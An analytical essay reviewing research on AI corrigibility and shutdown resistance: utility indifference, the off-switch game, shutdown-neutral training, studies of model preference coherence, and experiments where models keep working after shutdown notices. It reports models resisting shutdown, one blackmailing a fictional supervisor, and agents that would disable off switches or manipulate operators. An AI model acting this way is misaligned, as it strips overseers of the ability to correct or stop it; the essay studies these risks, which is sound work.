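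The theorems therefore support a conditional claim. If staying on serves an agent's goal better, and nothing else it cares about outweighs this, the agent has a reason to prevent shutdown. Greater intelligence then makes it more likely to notice that reason and act on it successfully. Many ordinary goals meet the first condition, at least until the task is done. The second depends on the agent's other concerns, including whether it minds disobeying. We can't learn from theorems about randomly chosen goals how often training will produce agents that mind disobeying.

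## Can an agent be highly intelligent and still accept correction?

Some researchers have tried to design agents that prefer not to disobey, or that at least have no reason to resist control. A single working design would refute the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist control, even if ordinary training never produced an agent that accepts it.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, expect more of a corrigible agent than stopping on command. They set four conditions:

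- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Without the last three requirements, an agent could comply whenever its button is pressed but still talk its operators out of pressing it, or build a second agent that has no button.

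A simple approach is to give an agent an ordinary goal and subtract points for lying or for blocking its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues reject this because the agent would still gain from misleading people, so it would have a reason to look for ways to do so that the definition of "lying" doesn't cover. A more intelligent agent would be better at finding them. The researchers compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by building a refrigerator into it. They wanted a goal that gives the agent no reason to resist correction.

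### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Soares and colleagues want an agent with a shutdown button to stop when somebody presses it, to have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, to build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise to do its normal job. Their main candidate for meeting these requirements, utility indifference, builds on an idea of Armstrong's.

The agent from the earlier example values staying on at 10 and shutdown at 4, so it tries to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If it receives a bonus of 6 whenever someone presses the button, both outcomes are worth 10 and it has nothing to gain by interfering. With a bonus of 8, shutdown would be worth 12 and the agent would want the button pressed. A fixed bonus also stops working if the value of either outcome changes. If the agent wins a lottery, for example, staying on becomes worth more than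 10, and the agent again has a reason to prevent shutdown.

The scheme therefore calculates a separate bonus, f(a), for each action a that the agent could take before anyone decides about the button:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

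Here U<sub>N</sub> measures success at the agent's normal task, and U<sub>S</sub> is highest when the agent shuts down properly. Once the button is pressed, the agent can no longer change f(a), so the best it can do is shut down. Before then, it expects the same value whether or not the button will be pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that it therefore wouldn't sacrifice any performance on its normal task to change the chance of a press. Their proofs assume a perfect planner, so the result doesn't depend on the agent failing to understand what the button does.

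The scheme still fails, partly because of how the agent would design other machines. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and could make the machinery halt when someone presses the button. This feature is wasted effort if nobody presses the button, and if somebody does, the bonus makes up for whatever the agent loses because of the runaway machinery. The agent therefore won't make even the slightest effort to include the feature, which breaks the fourth condition.

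The other problem is that the bonus can give the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of "no press" would be 10. The bonus raises the value of a press to match, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might do something destructive after every bad outcome to make people press it.

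Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still wide open. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, claims to have solved their version of it. Holtman adds a "safety layer" that transforms the agent's reward function, and proves that the resulting agent meets all their requirements for a shutdown button, including the one about successors.

The paper's running example is an agent in charge of a car factory. It earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the people in this world decide against petrol cars and press a button, and from then on the agent loses 2 for each petrol car. In any step, the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed later. Holtman gave the agent perfect knowledge of how its world works, so no agent could plan better in it. Without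 the safety layer, the agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect. When lobbying was very effective, it kept building petrol cars throughout.

Raising the reward for electric cars made after the button press to 2 removed the agent's incentive to influence when the press happened. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. The safety layer makes the agent calculate the right balance itself, so nobody has to guess this number in advance. An agent with the layer also has an incentive to protect the layer's key parts.

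This is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence alone brings resistance, because the same perfect planner lobbies under one reward function and accepts correction under another. But the proof covers only "non-hostile" universes, since outside forces might be strong enough to break the layer. It also assumes that someone has written out the agent's reward function exactly. Holtman also mentions later work describing an agent that met every requirement but was still less corrigible than people would like, so the list of requirements may be incomplete.

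### Deferring to someone who knows better

Utility indifference makes an agent indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explores how an agent could instead want people to be able to switch it off.

"The Off-Switch Game" describes a robot that is considering an action on a person's behalf. The robot wants whatever is best for her but isn't sure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

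Suppose the robot thinks the act has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If she always allows good acts and stops bad ones, waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot waits. If she then switches it off, she has prevented what the robot itself would count as a mistake.

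Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the act could turn out well or badly. A perfect reasoner with the same beliefs would also wait, so the robot's deference isn't a result of bad reasoning.

If the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.3, so it is still the best option. But if the robot becomes 99% sure that the act is good, going ahead is worth 9.7 and waiting only about 9.4, so the robot will go ahead without asking and will disable the off switch if it has to.

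| How sure the robot is that the act is good | How often the person is wrong | Go ahead | Switch off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Never | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 5% | −2 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 99% | Never | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 5% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.4 |

If she is wrong 5% of the time, the robot stops deferring once it is more than about 97.4% sure that the action is good. When it is 99% sure, waiting is worthwhile only if she is wrong less than 2% of the time, and when it is 99.9% sure, only if she is wrong less than 0.2% of the time. As the robot grows more certain, it sees less chance that her veto will save it from a loss of 20, while the chance that she will block something worth 10 hardly changes.

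Greater intelligence could make the robot less likely to defer, because a robot that knows more will often be more certain, and a person will make more mistakes about proposals she can't follow. If she were wrong 30% of the time, the robot would stop deferring once it was about 82% certain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the same trade-off for a more realistic person, who seldom errs when a lot is at stake. The robot's beliefs about the value of the act form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

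$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π′ is the rate at which her willingness to allow the act rises with its real value, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. As the robot becomes certain, σ shrinks towards zero and only the negative term remains. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

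Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful to its user, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The robot may be right to stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. If the robot's 99% confidence is justified, the person in the worked example also does better when it ignores her, getting 9.7 on average instead of 9.4. But a robot with badly mistaken beliefs would do the same calculation and be just as willing to ignore her.

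Neth (2025) makes this a central criticism in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The off-switch game was attractive because the robot would always defer to people who knew what they wanted, so designers wouldn't have to specify the right goal. But once people can mislead the robot, designers have to give it the right starting beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard.

In Neth's example, an assistant thinks that a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If the chance that her answer is misleading is above about 1.2%, the assistant does better by booking without asking. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or the assistant might mishear her. A designer could try to make the assistant ignore this possibility, but an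 assistant that thought people never mislead would be bad at many jobs.

An agent can also listen to people without deferring to them. Suppose the robot that is 99% sure its act is good asks a person anyway, and she says no. If she errs 5% of the time, she is 19 times more likely to say no to a bad act than to a good one, so the robot's confidence drops to about 84%. Going ahead is still worth about 5.2, so the robot overrules her even though it has taken her answer fully into account.

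Neth also doubts that every advanced agent would want to listen. I. J. Good proved that an agent never expects to do worse by taking free information, provided it maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard for any real computer in large problems, and an agent that allows for its own updating errors can sometimes have good reason to refuse free information. These cases show that the guarantee is fragile, but we don't know how often they would arise.

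Critics of the off-switch game also raise the problem of "fully updated deference". The robot lets a person switch it off because her choices are evidence of what she wants. Once it has learned everything it can from those choices, it has no further reason to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch first, then learn what she wants from them and decide for itself. A more intelligent agent would probably find more of these sources, such as its users' old messages.

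An agent that is unsure of its goal might also be trying to learn the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction. The system would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

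### Having no preference about when shutdown comes

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that can accept shutdown without believing that people know better than it does. The agent has Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible history of the agent up to its shutdown. It can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

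Suppose the agent is analysing data for an economist. If it shuts down after 50,000 steps, it can deliver an analysis that scores 5 or one that scores 3. If it shuts down after 100,000 steps, it can deliver one that scores 9 or one that scores 7. It prefers 5 to 3 and 9 to 7, but it has no preference between any outcome with the earlier shutdown and any outcome with the later one, even when the scores are 3 and 9.

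The agent has no ranking of short histories against long ones, so its preferences are incomplete. It can't value them equally, because if the long 9 were exactly as good as both the short 3 and the short 5, then the short 3 and the short 5 would be equally good, but the agent prefers the 5. The main theorems that predict resistance to shutdown assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to this agent. In practice, Thornley counts an agent as having no preference between two options if it picks between them at random.

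In less tidy choices, an agent can usually change only the probability of an early shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with equal-length preferences won't sacrifice performance to change it. Suppose the agent is summarizing a legal case, with a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when the summary would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. The agent could spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the scores would fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary agent would write it. Thornley's agent compares the scores at each shutdown time, sees that the script lowers both, and doesn't write it. It behaves roughly as if it were certain that it couldn't change when it will be shut down.

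Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a way to train such agents, which Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied to more advanced ones. The agents move around small grids of up to 25 squares, collecting coins before shutdown. If they step on a button, they get more time. Each agent plays the same grid 32 times in a row without remembering its earlier choices, and its reward on each run is

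$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. Dividing by m removes the incentive to choose long runs. If the best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one, the agent earns the same reward for collecting either.

The other factor discourages repetition. Here i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, and λ is 0.9. If the agent's first nine runs were all long, a tenth long run earns about 0.62 times the basic reward, and a short run about 1.61 times. An agent that can't remember its choices can't deliberately alternate between lengths, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then doing as well as it can in that time.

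The October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports results for agents trained with two standard algorithms and tested on 200 grids they had never seen. Neutrality is 0 if an agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each length half the time. The agents scored about 0.75 with one algorithm and 0.77 with the other. A score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length roughly 79% of the time. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.

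The neutral agents also collected 74% of the coins available in the time they had chosen, compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the random choices may have kept the neutral agents from overfitting to those grids.

Cullen and colleagues also trained language models on written choices like the economist's analysis. Some of their first results depended on the order of the options, so they reran the tests with four larger models. In choices like the one about the legal summary, Qwen3-14B gave something up to delay shutdown in 87% of its answers after ordinary training and in 68% after the new training. Gemma 4 12B fell only from 98% to 93%. The effect was larger when there was less to gain, with Qwen3-14B falling from 71% to 45% and Gemma from 91% to 73%.

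The models still changed the shutdown time in at least 95% of answers when doing so was free and improved their scores, so this wasn't just randomness. But in the main test, all four models paid for more time in about two thirds of answers or more. They were also choosing between written options and did not face an actual shutdown.

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up the benefits of running for longer. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 4, an ordinary agent always takes the long run and collects 4, while a neutral agent collects 3 on average. If the coin in the long run is worth 1,000, the ordinary agent collects 1,000 and the neutral agent averages 501. The neutral agent still gets the top score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because the measure compares it only with agents that had the same amount of time.

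Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will be richer if he doesn't, whether or not he goes to jail. The man overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They chose it because an agent that simply maximised coins would prefer longer runs, and might resist shutdown to get them. The objection also has less force when operators decide how long an agent runs, since they can give it the longer run. But neutrality would still make an agent somewhat less useful. For example, a neutral agent processing hospital records overnight wouldn't sacrifice any of its work to prevent its own computer from crashing. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown, which Thorstad thinks the existing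 arguments haven't established.

Equal-length preferences don't solve the problem of successors either. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that the agent would create a helper if doing so looked worthwhile at every possible shutdown time. The defender adds that exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and that the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing.

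### Accepting correction from someone who is wrong

An agent may accept correction because it thinks the person correcting it knows better, or because accepting correction is one of its own goals or rules. A patient takes her doctor's advice because the doctor knows more about medicine. Footballers accept a referee's decision even when they can see it is wrong.

An agent that defers to its operators because they know more, as a patient defers to a doctor, will defer less as its knowledge surpasses theirs. It may keep deferring for longer on questions about what people want, since even a brilliant doctor has to ask which side effects a patient would rather live with. But a system that could predict the patient's answer better than the patient could give it would not need to ask.

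Acceptance like the footballers' doesn't depend on who is right, so it can survive a growing gap in intelligence, but it has to be strong enough. When the person said no to the robot that had been 99% sure, going ahead was still worth about 5.2, so a robot that also valued obedience would stop only if obeying was worth more than that. If the stakes were a hundred times larger, going ahead would be worth more than 500, and a wish to obey that was just strong enough before would no longer stop the robot. An agent that weighs obedience against its other goals may therefore disobey when the most is at stake.

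A constraint that overrides every other goal avoids this problem, but Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that preserved its shutdown behaviour above all else might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. An absolute rule to obey also does little good if the agent can talk people out of giving the order, and a more intelligent agent would probably be better at that. Soares and colleagues therefore include not manipulating people among their conditions.

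A more extreme design makes shutdown the agent's final goal. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson suggest that such an agent would do useful work in order to be switched off, and that if it worked out how to escape human control, it would shut down instead of harming anyone. Greater intelligence would make it more likely to shut down, but might also make it better at manipulating people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson think the risk of manipulation is less serious than it looks.

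So intelligence and the acceptance of correction are compatible in principle, but the proofs describe agents that have exactly the specified goals or preferences, and developers can't yet guarantee that training will produce such agents. Suppose a trained system has always stopped when asked. It may have a lasting commitment to accept correction, it may stop only because it thinks its operators usually know better, or it may be hiding other goals because it expects a penalty for disobeying. All three kinds of system would behave the same way until they were confident that their operators were wrong and that they could get away with ignoring them, and it would be dangerous to discover the difference then.

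Thornley expects equal-length preferences to be easier to train reliably than good values, because they are simple and developers can easily observe how long an agent chose to run. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

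## Do AI systems pursue goals more consistently as they become more capable?

A system can keep a commitment to accept correction, or protect a hidden goal, only if its goals are fairly stable. The argument that a smarter agent would resist shutdown also assumes a lasting final goal, since a system whose goals changed every hour might disable its off switch and then repair it. So people who expect resistance to grow with intelligence usually assume that coherence grows too, meaning that a smarter system's choices look more like the consistent pursuit of one set of goals.

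### The argument from exploitation

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each swap. If it starts with an apple, three swaps with a trader will leave it with an apple again and three pence poorer. Mathematicians have proved that an agent whose preferences never run in circles, and which meets three other conditions, will act as if it were maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Breaking these conditions supposedly lets traders exploit an agent in this way. Some people therefore argue that a highly capable AI would avoid such exploitation and so would act like a maximiser.

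Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doubts almost every step of the argument that advanced AI will become a maximiser to avoid exploitation. One of the consistency conditions, continuity, roughly requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of something bad for the chance of something better, and nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss to agents who break it. A trader would also need to know the AI's preferences and have the right goods to offer, and perfect consistency takes computing power that the AI could put to better use. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences even when every member is consistent, and companies survive this. Any behaviour also counts as maximising something. For example, an agent that seems to trade food in circles may simply want a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple. Bales allows that avoiding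 exploitation may push advanced AI towards maximising, but thinks we learn little from this without knowing what the AI wants.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, EJT goes further and denies that any theorem shows what the argument needs, namely that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to choose strategies worse than some available alternative.

We have to measure whether real systems become more coherent as they become more capable. The test has to specify in advance what the preferences are about, because otherwise every system would count as coherent.

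### Utilities fitted to stated preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They told the models to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options and pooled the answers, because a model with no real preference often picks the same letter whichever outcome it stands for.

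They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome gets a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the predicted chance that the model picks x over y is

$$\Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the subscripts show which outcome each mean or variance belongs to. If x's mean is 1 higher than y's and the two variances add up to 1, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. If a model often has circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x, no set of utilities will predict its choices well.

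Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and found that a utility function fit the choices of larger models better. Larger models had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model choosing at random would have them in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, and the value they gave to a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average value of its possible results.

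Another test used open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a Boston museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, far better than chance given the many paintings to choose from. In the remaining answers, up to 40%, they named something they had ranked lower. The test also didn't measure whether models pursue a goal through a series of actions.

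The study's corrigibility score bears more directly on control. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, and measured how much the model valued each future. The score is the correlation between that value and the strength of the original preference. A low score means the model places especially low value on futures in which its strongest preferences have flipped. Larger models scored lower. Mazeika and colleagues found this concerning, but wrote that their results "do not indicate that present-day models actively resist interventions".

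In the study, the model only compares descriptions of the future. Nobody tries to retrain it or gives it a way to stop them. A model could dislike a change to its values without resisting it, as a patient can dislike the thought of an operation and still let the surgeon go ahead. A falling score might even be a good sign, because a model's strongest preferences probably include not wanting an asteroid to devastate the Earth, and a decent model should dislike the idea of coming to want that. But a model with bad values could be just as attached to them, and some of the preferences in the study were bad. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

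As models got larger, they also came to strongly oppose outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, although some capable models were exceptions. They moderately favoured other kinds of power, regardless of size. If smarter systems want power as a means to other goals, larger models might have been expected to favour both kinds more. However, companies train their models to give acceptable answers, and a model that had learned to do so would express the same dislike of coercion whatever it would do in practice.

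### Later tests of the same preferences

The most capable models in that study included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have since surpassed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the exercise on seven later models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so this part of the result holds up well.

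Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They set writing tasks such as essays and grant abstracts, framed as a competition, and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other AI models compared the entries without knowing which were written for high-ranked outcomes.

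| What the researchers varied | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An explicit plea for effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and the second shows that the models weren't already doing their best. So a coherent ranking of outcomes doesn't mean that a model will work harder to bring about the ones it ranks highest. The third figure is a reason not to conclude that models are indifferent to consequences, since they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. They may respond to what their training has marked as wrong and ignore milder preferences, or they may follow a principle that good work shouldn't depend on who benefits.

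In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) question whether models' preferences are coherent. If a model would rather a country gained a free press than a new park, it should still prefer the press when the press becomes freer. Ajayi and colleagues took statements from the 2025 study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements and checked whether a model's preference for a version ever fell as the versions became more desirable.

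When models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. Against the outside statements, however, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences were free of drops. In the GPT-5.4 family, the largest model was not the most consistent:

| Model | Sequences without a drop, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
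| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A sequence fails the test if it contains a single small drop, even if the model's choices mostly follow the right order, as they usually did. But a model that chooses the same side in every version gets a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, and its choices hardly changed from one version to the next, so I would be careful about ranking models by this score. The drops are still contradictions, and they were most common on contested subjects such as religion and personal freedom.

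Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences barely changed when they translated the questions or placed them in software logs, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models rank countries differently depending on the deployment context.

### The pattern of errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while a muddled one should go wrong in different ways. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

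$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Their measure, "error-incoherence", is the variance divided by the total error, so it runs from 0 for perfectly consistent errors to 1 for errors due entirely to variance.

If the right answer to a two-option question is written as (0, 1) and the wrong one as (1, 0), each wrong answer has an error of 1² + 1² = 2 in the squared-error version of the measure. A model that is always wrong has no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that is wrong half the time at random has an average answer of (0.5, 0.5), and bias and variance each contribute 0.5 to its average error.

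| How often the model is wrong | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One time in ten | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last row is awkward because the model has become more "incoherent" by getting better. Across a set of questions, incoherence depends on whether the mistakes fall on the same questions each time. A model that always gets nine questions right and the tenth wrong is also wrong one time in ten, but its incoherence is 0.

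The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning, but their errors were less consistent. On one question about being disconnected, chosen because the answers varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt.

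Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and the incoherence of its errors as inconsistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as scattered as those of smaller models, or more so. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their ability to identify the lowest point improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

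They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They made an exception for badly chosen training objectives, because a better-trained system comes closer to doing whatever its training rewarded. Wiener's bottle factory fails in this way. Its incoherence is 0 because it makes the same mistake every day, but it does not resist control.

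RobertM objected in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with the danger. A model with small variance and much smaller bias scores as incoherent, because nearly all its error is variance, but it could still pursue a harmful goal. A broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. In the comments, members of the research team conceded that the term "coherence" had confused readers and that some of their writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. They defended the main finding and argued that deception would show up as bias, because a deceptive system would consistently produce an outcome that people didn't want. That is true once the system acts on its goal, but while it is behaving well to pass tests, its errors may be ordinary slips unrelated to that goal.

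*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result about longer reasoning. A long chain of plausible reasoning can probably reach more of the possible answers than a short one, whoever is reasoning, so the scatter in answers may come from the questions and not the models. This is a fair point about the cause, but it matters less to someone who has to rely on the model, since the answers are scattered either way. RobertM accepts that errors become less consistent on longer tasks. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the scatter has several causes, which need different remedies.

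### How both findings can be true

Mazeika and colleagues studied something like models' preferences, while Hägele and colleagues studied how much models' errors vary between attempts. A model could have stable preferences and still make varied errors, just as a chess player may always prefer winning to drawing but blunder differently in every game. Mazeika and colleagues also pooled repeated answers before fitting utilities, which removed much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. The two studies roughly agree where they overlap. Larger models were more consistent both when choosing between "A" and "B", which is about as short as a task can be, and on Hägele and colleagues' easy questions.

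The findings on reasoning also conflict less than they seem to. Reasoning made preferences more consistent in the GPT-5.4 family, and a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent for most of the models that Hägele and colleagues tested. Errors were less consistent when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on a given question.

Neither study shows that more capable systems have stronger goals of their own. The 2026 tests cast doubt on this for the preferences models state, at least up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. But resisting control may not require such goals. Disabling an off switch can take a single decision, so scattered errors would protect people less against one act of sabotage than against a plot lasting months. Russell's robot needs to keep its goal only until it has fetched the coffee. As a commenter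 on RobertM's post points out, AI companies are deliberately training systems to stay on course for longer. Models that can finish a day's programming work can evidently pursue an assigned goal for that long.

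## Do more capable AI systems resist control more?

An assigned goal can be enough to make a model resist being shut down. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026; results first published in 2025), Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message told the model that the next fetch would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

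The apparent rise in resistance with capability comes from runs in which nobody had told the models to allow a shutdown. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate dropped to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else. All three models were near the top in capability, so something other than capability probably explains the gap between 0% and 72%.

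Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) suggests why the wording mattered so much. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Under their stricter test, a model complied only if its next action allowed the shutdown.

| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
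| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The model must comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown message comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. The instructions that brought full compliance also explained how to let the shutdown go ahead, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, treating inaction as compliance. When Gemini failed to comply with the simpler warning, its written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its answers. The Google DeepMind researchers concluded that the experiment gives little evidence of a survival drive, though they didn't rule one out.

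A commenter objected that obeying clear instructions shows only that a model prioritizes following instructions over the advantages of staying on. The model may still have inferred that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. A member of the team replied that this is self-preservation tied to one task, and that the results contain no evidence of general self-preservation. The commenter is right about the theory, since Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stay on just because it has an errand to finish. But people can control a model that stops whenever they clearly tell it to, whatever it has inferred about its task.

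Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Schlatter and colleagues' results that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. The maths task involved no significant harm, the results came from a single study of a single task, most of the trouble came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed the effect in the models that Google DeepMind tested. He accepts that some systems resist in some situations, and cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. His point about Grok 4 holds only for the runs with an instruction to comply, because o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 when that instruction was absent. His point about relying on a single study was strong, but there are now several other studies.

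### Stopping agents in the middle of their work

The largest of the newer studies dates from October 2026. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran 63,000 tests on seven models. They took a recording of an AI agent at work, cut it off at some point, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what the model did next. They used 50 recordings from each of three collections:

- SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair faults in real software;
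- Terminal-Bench 2, a set of varied jobs done by typing commands;
- SWE-chat, which contains developers' own sessions with coding agents.

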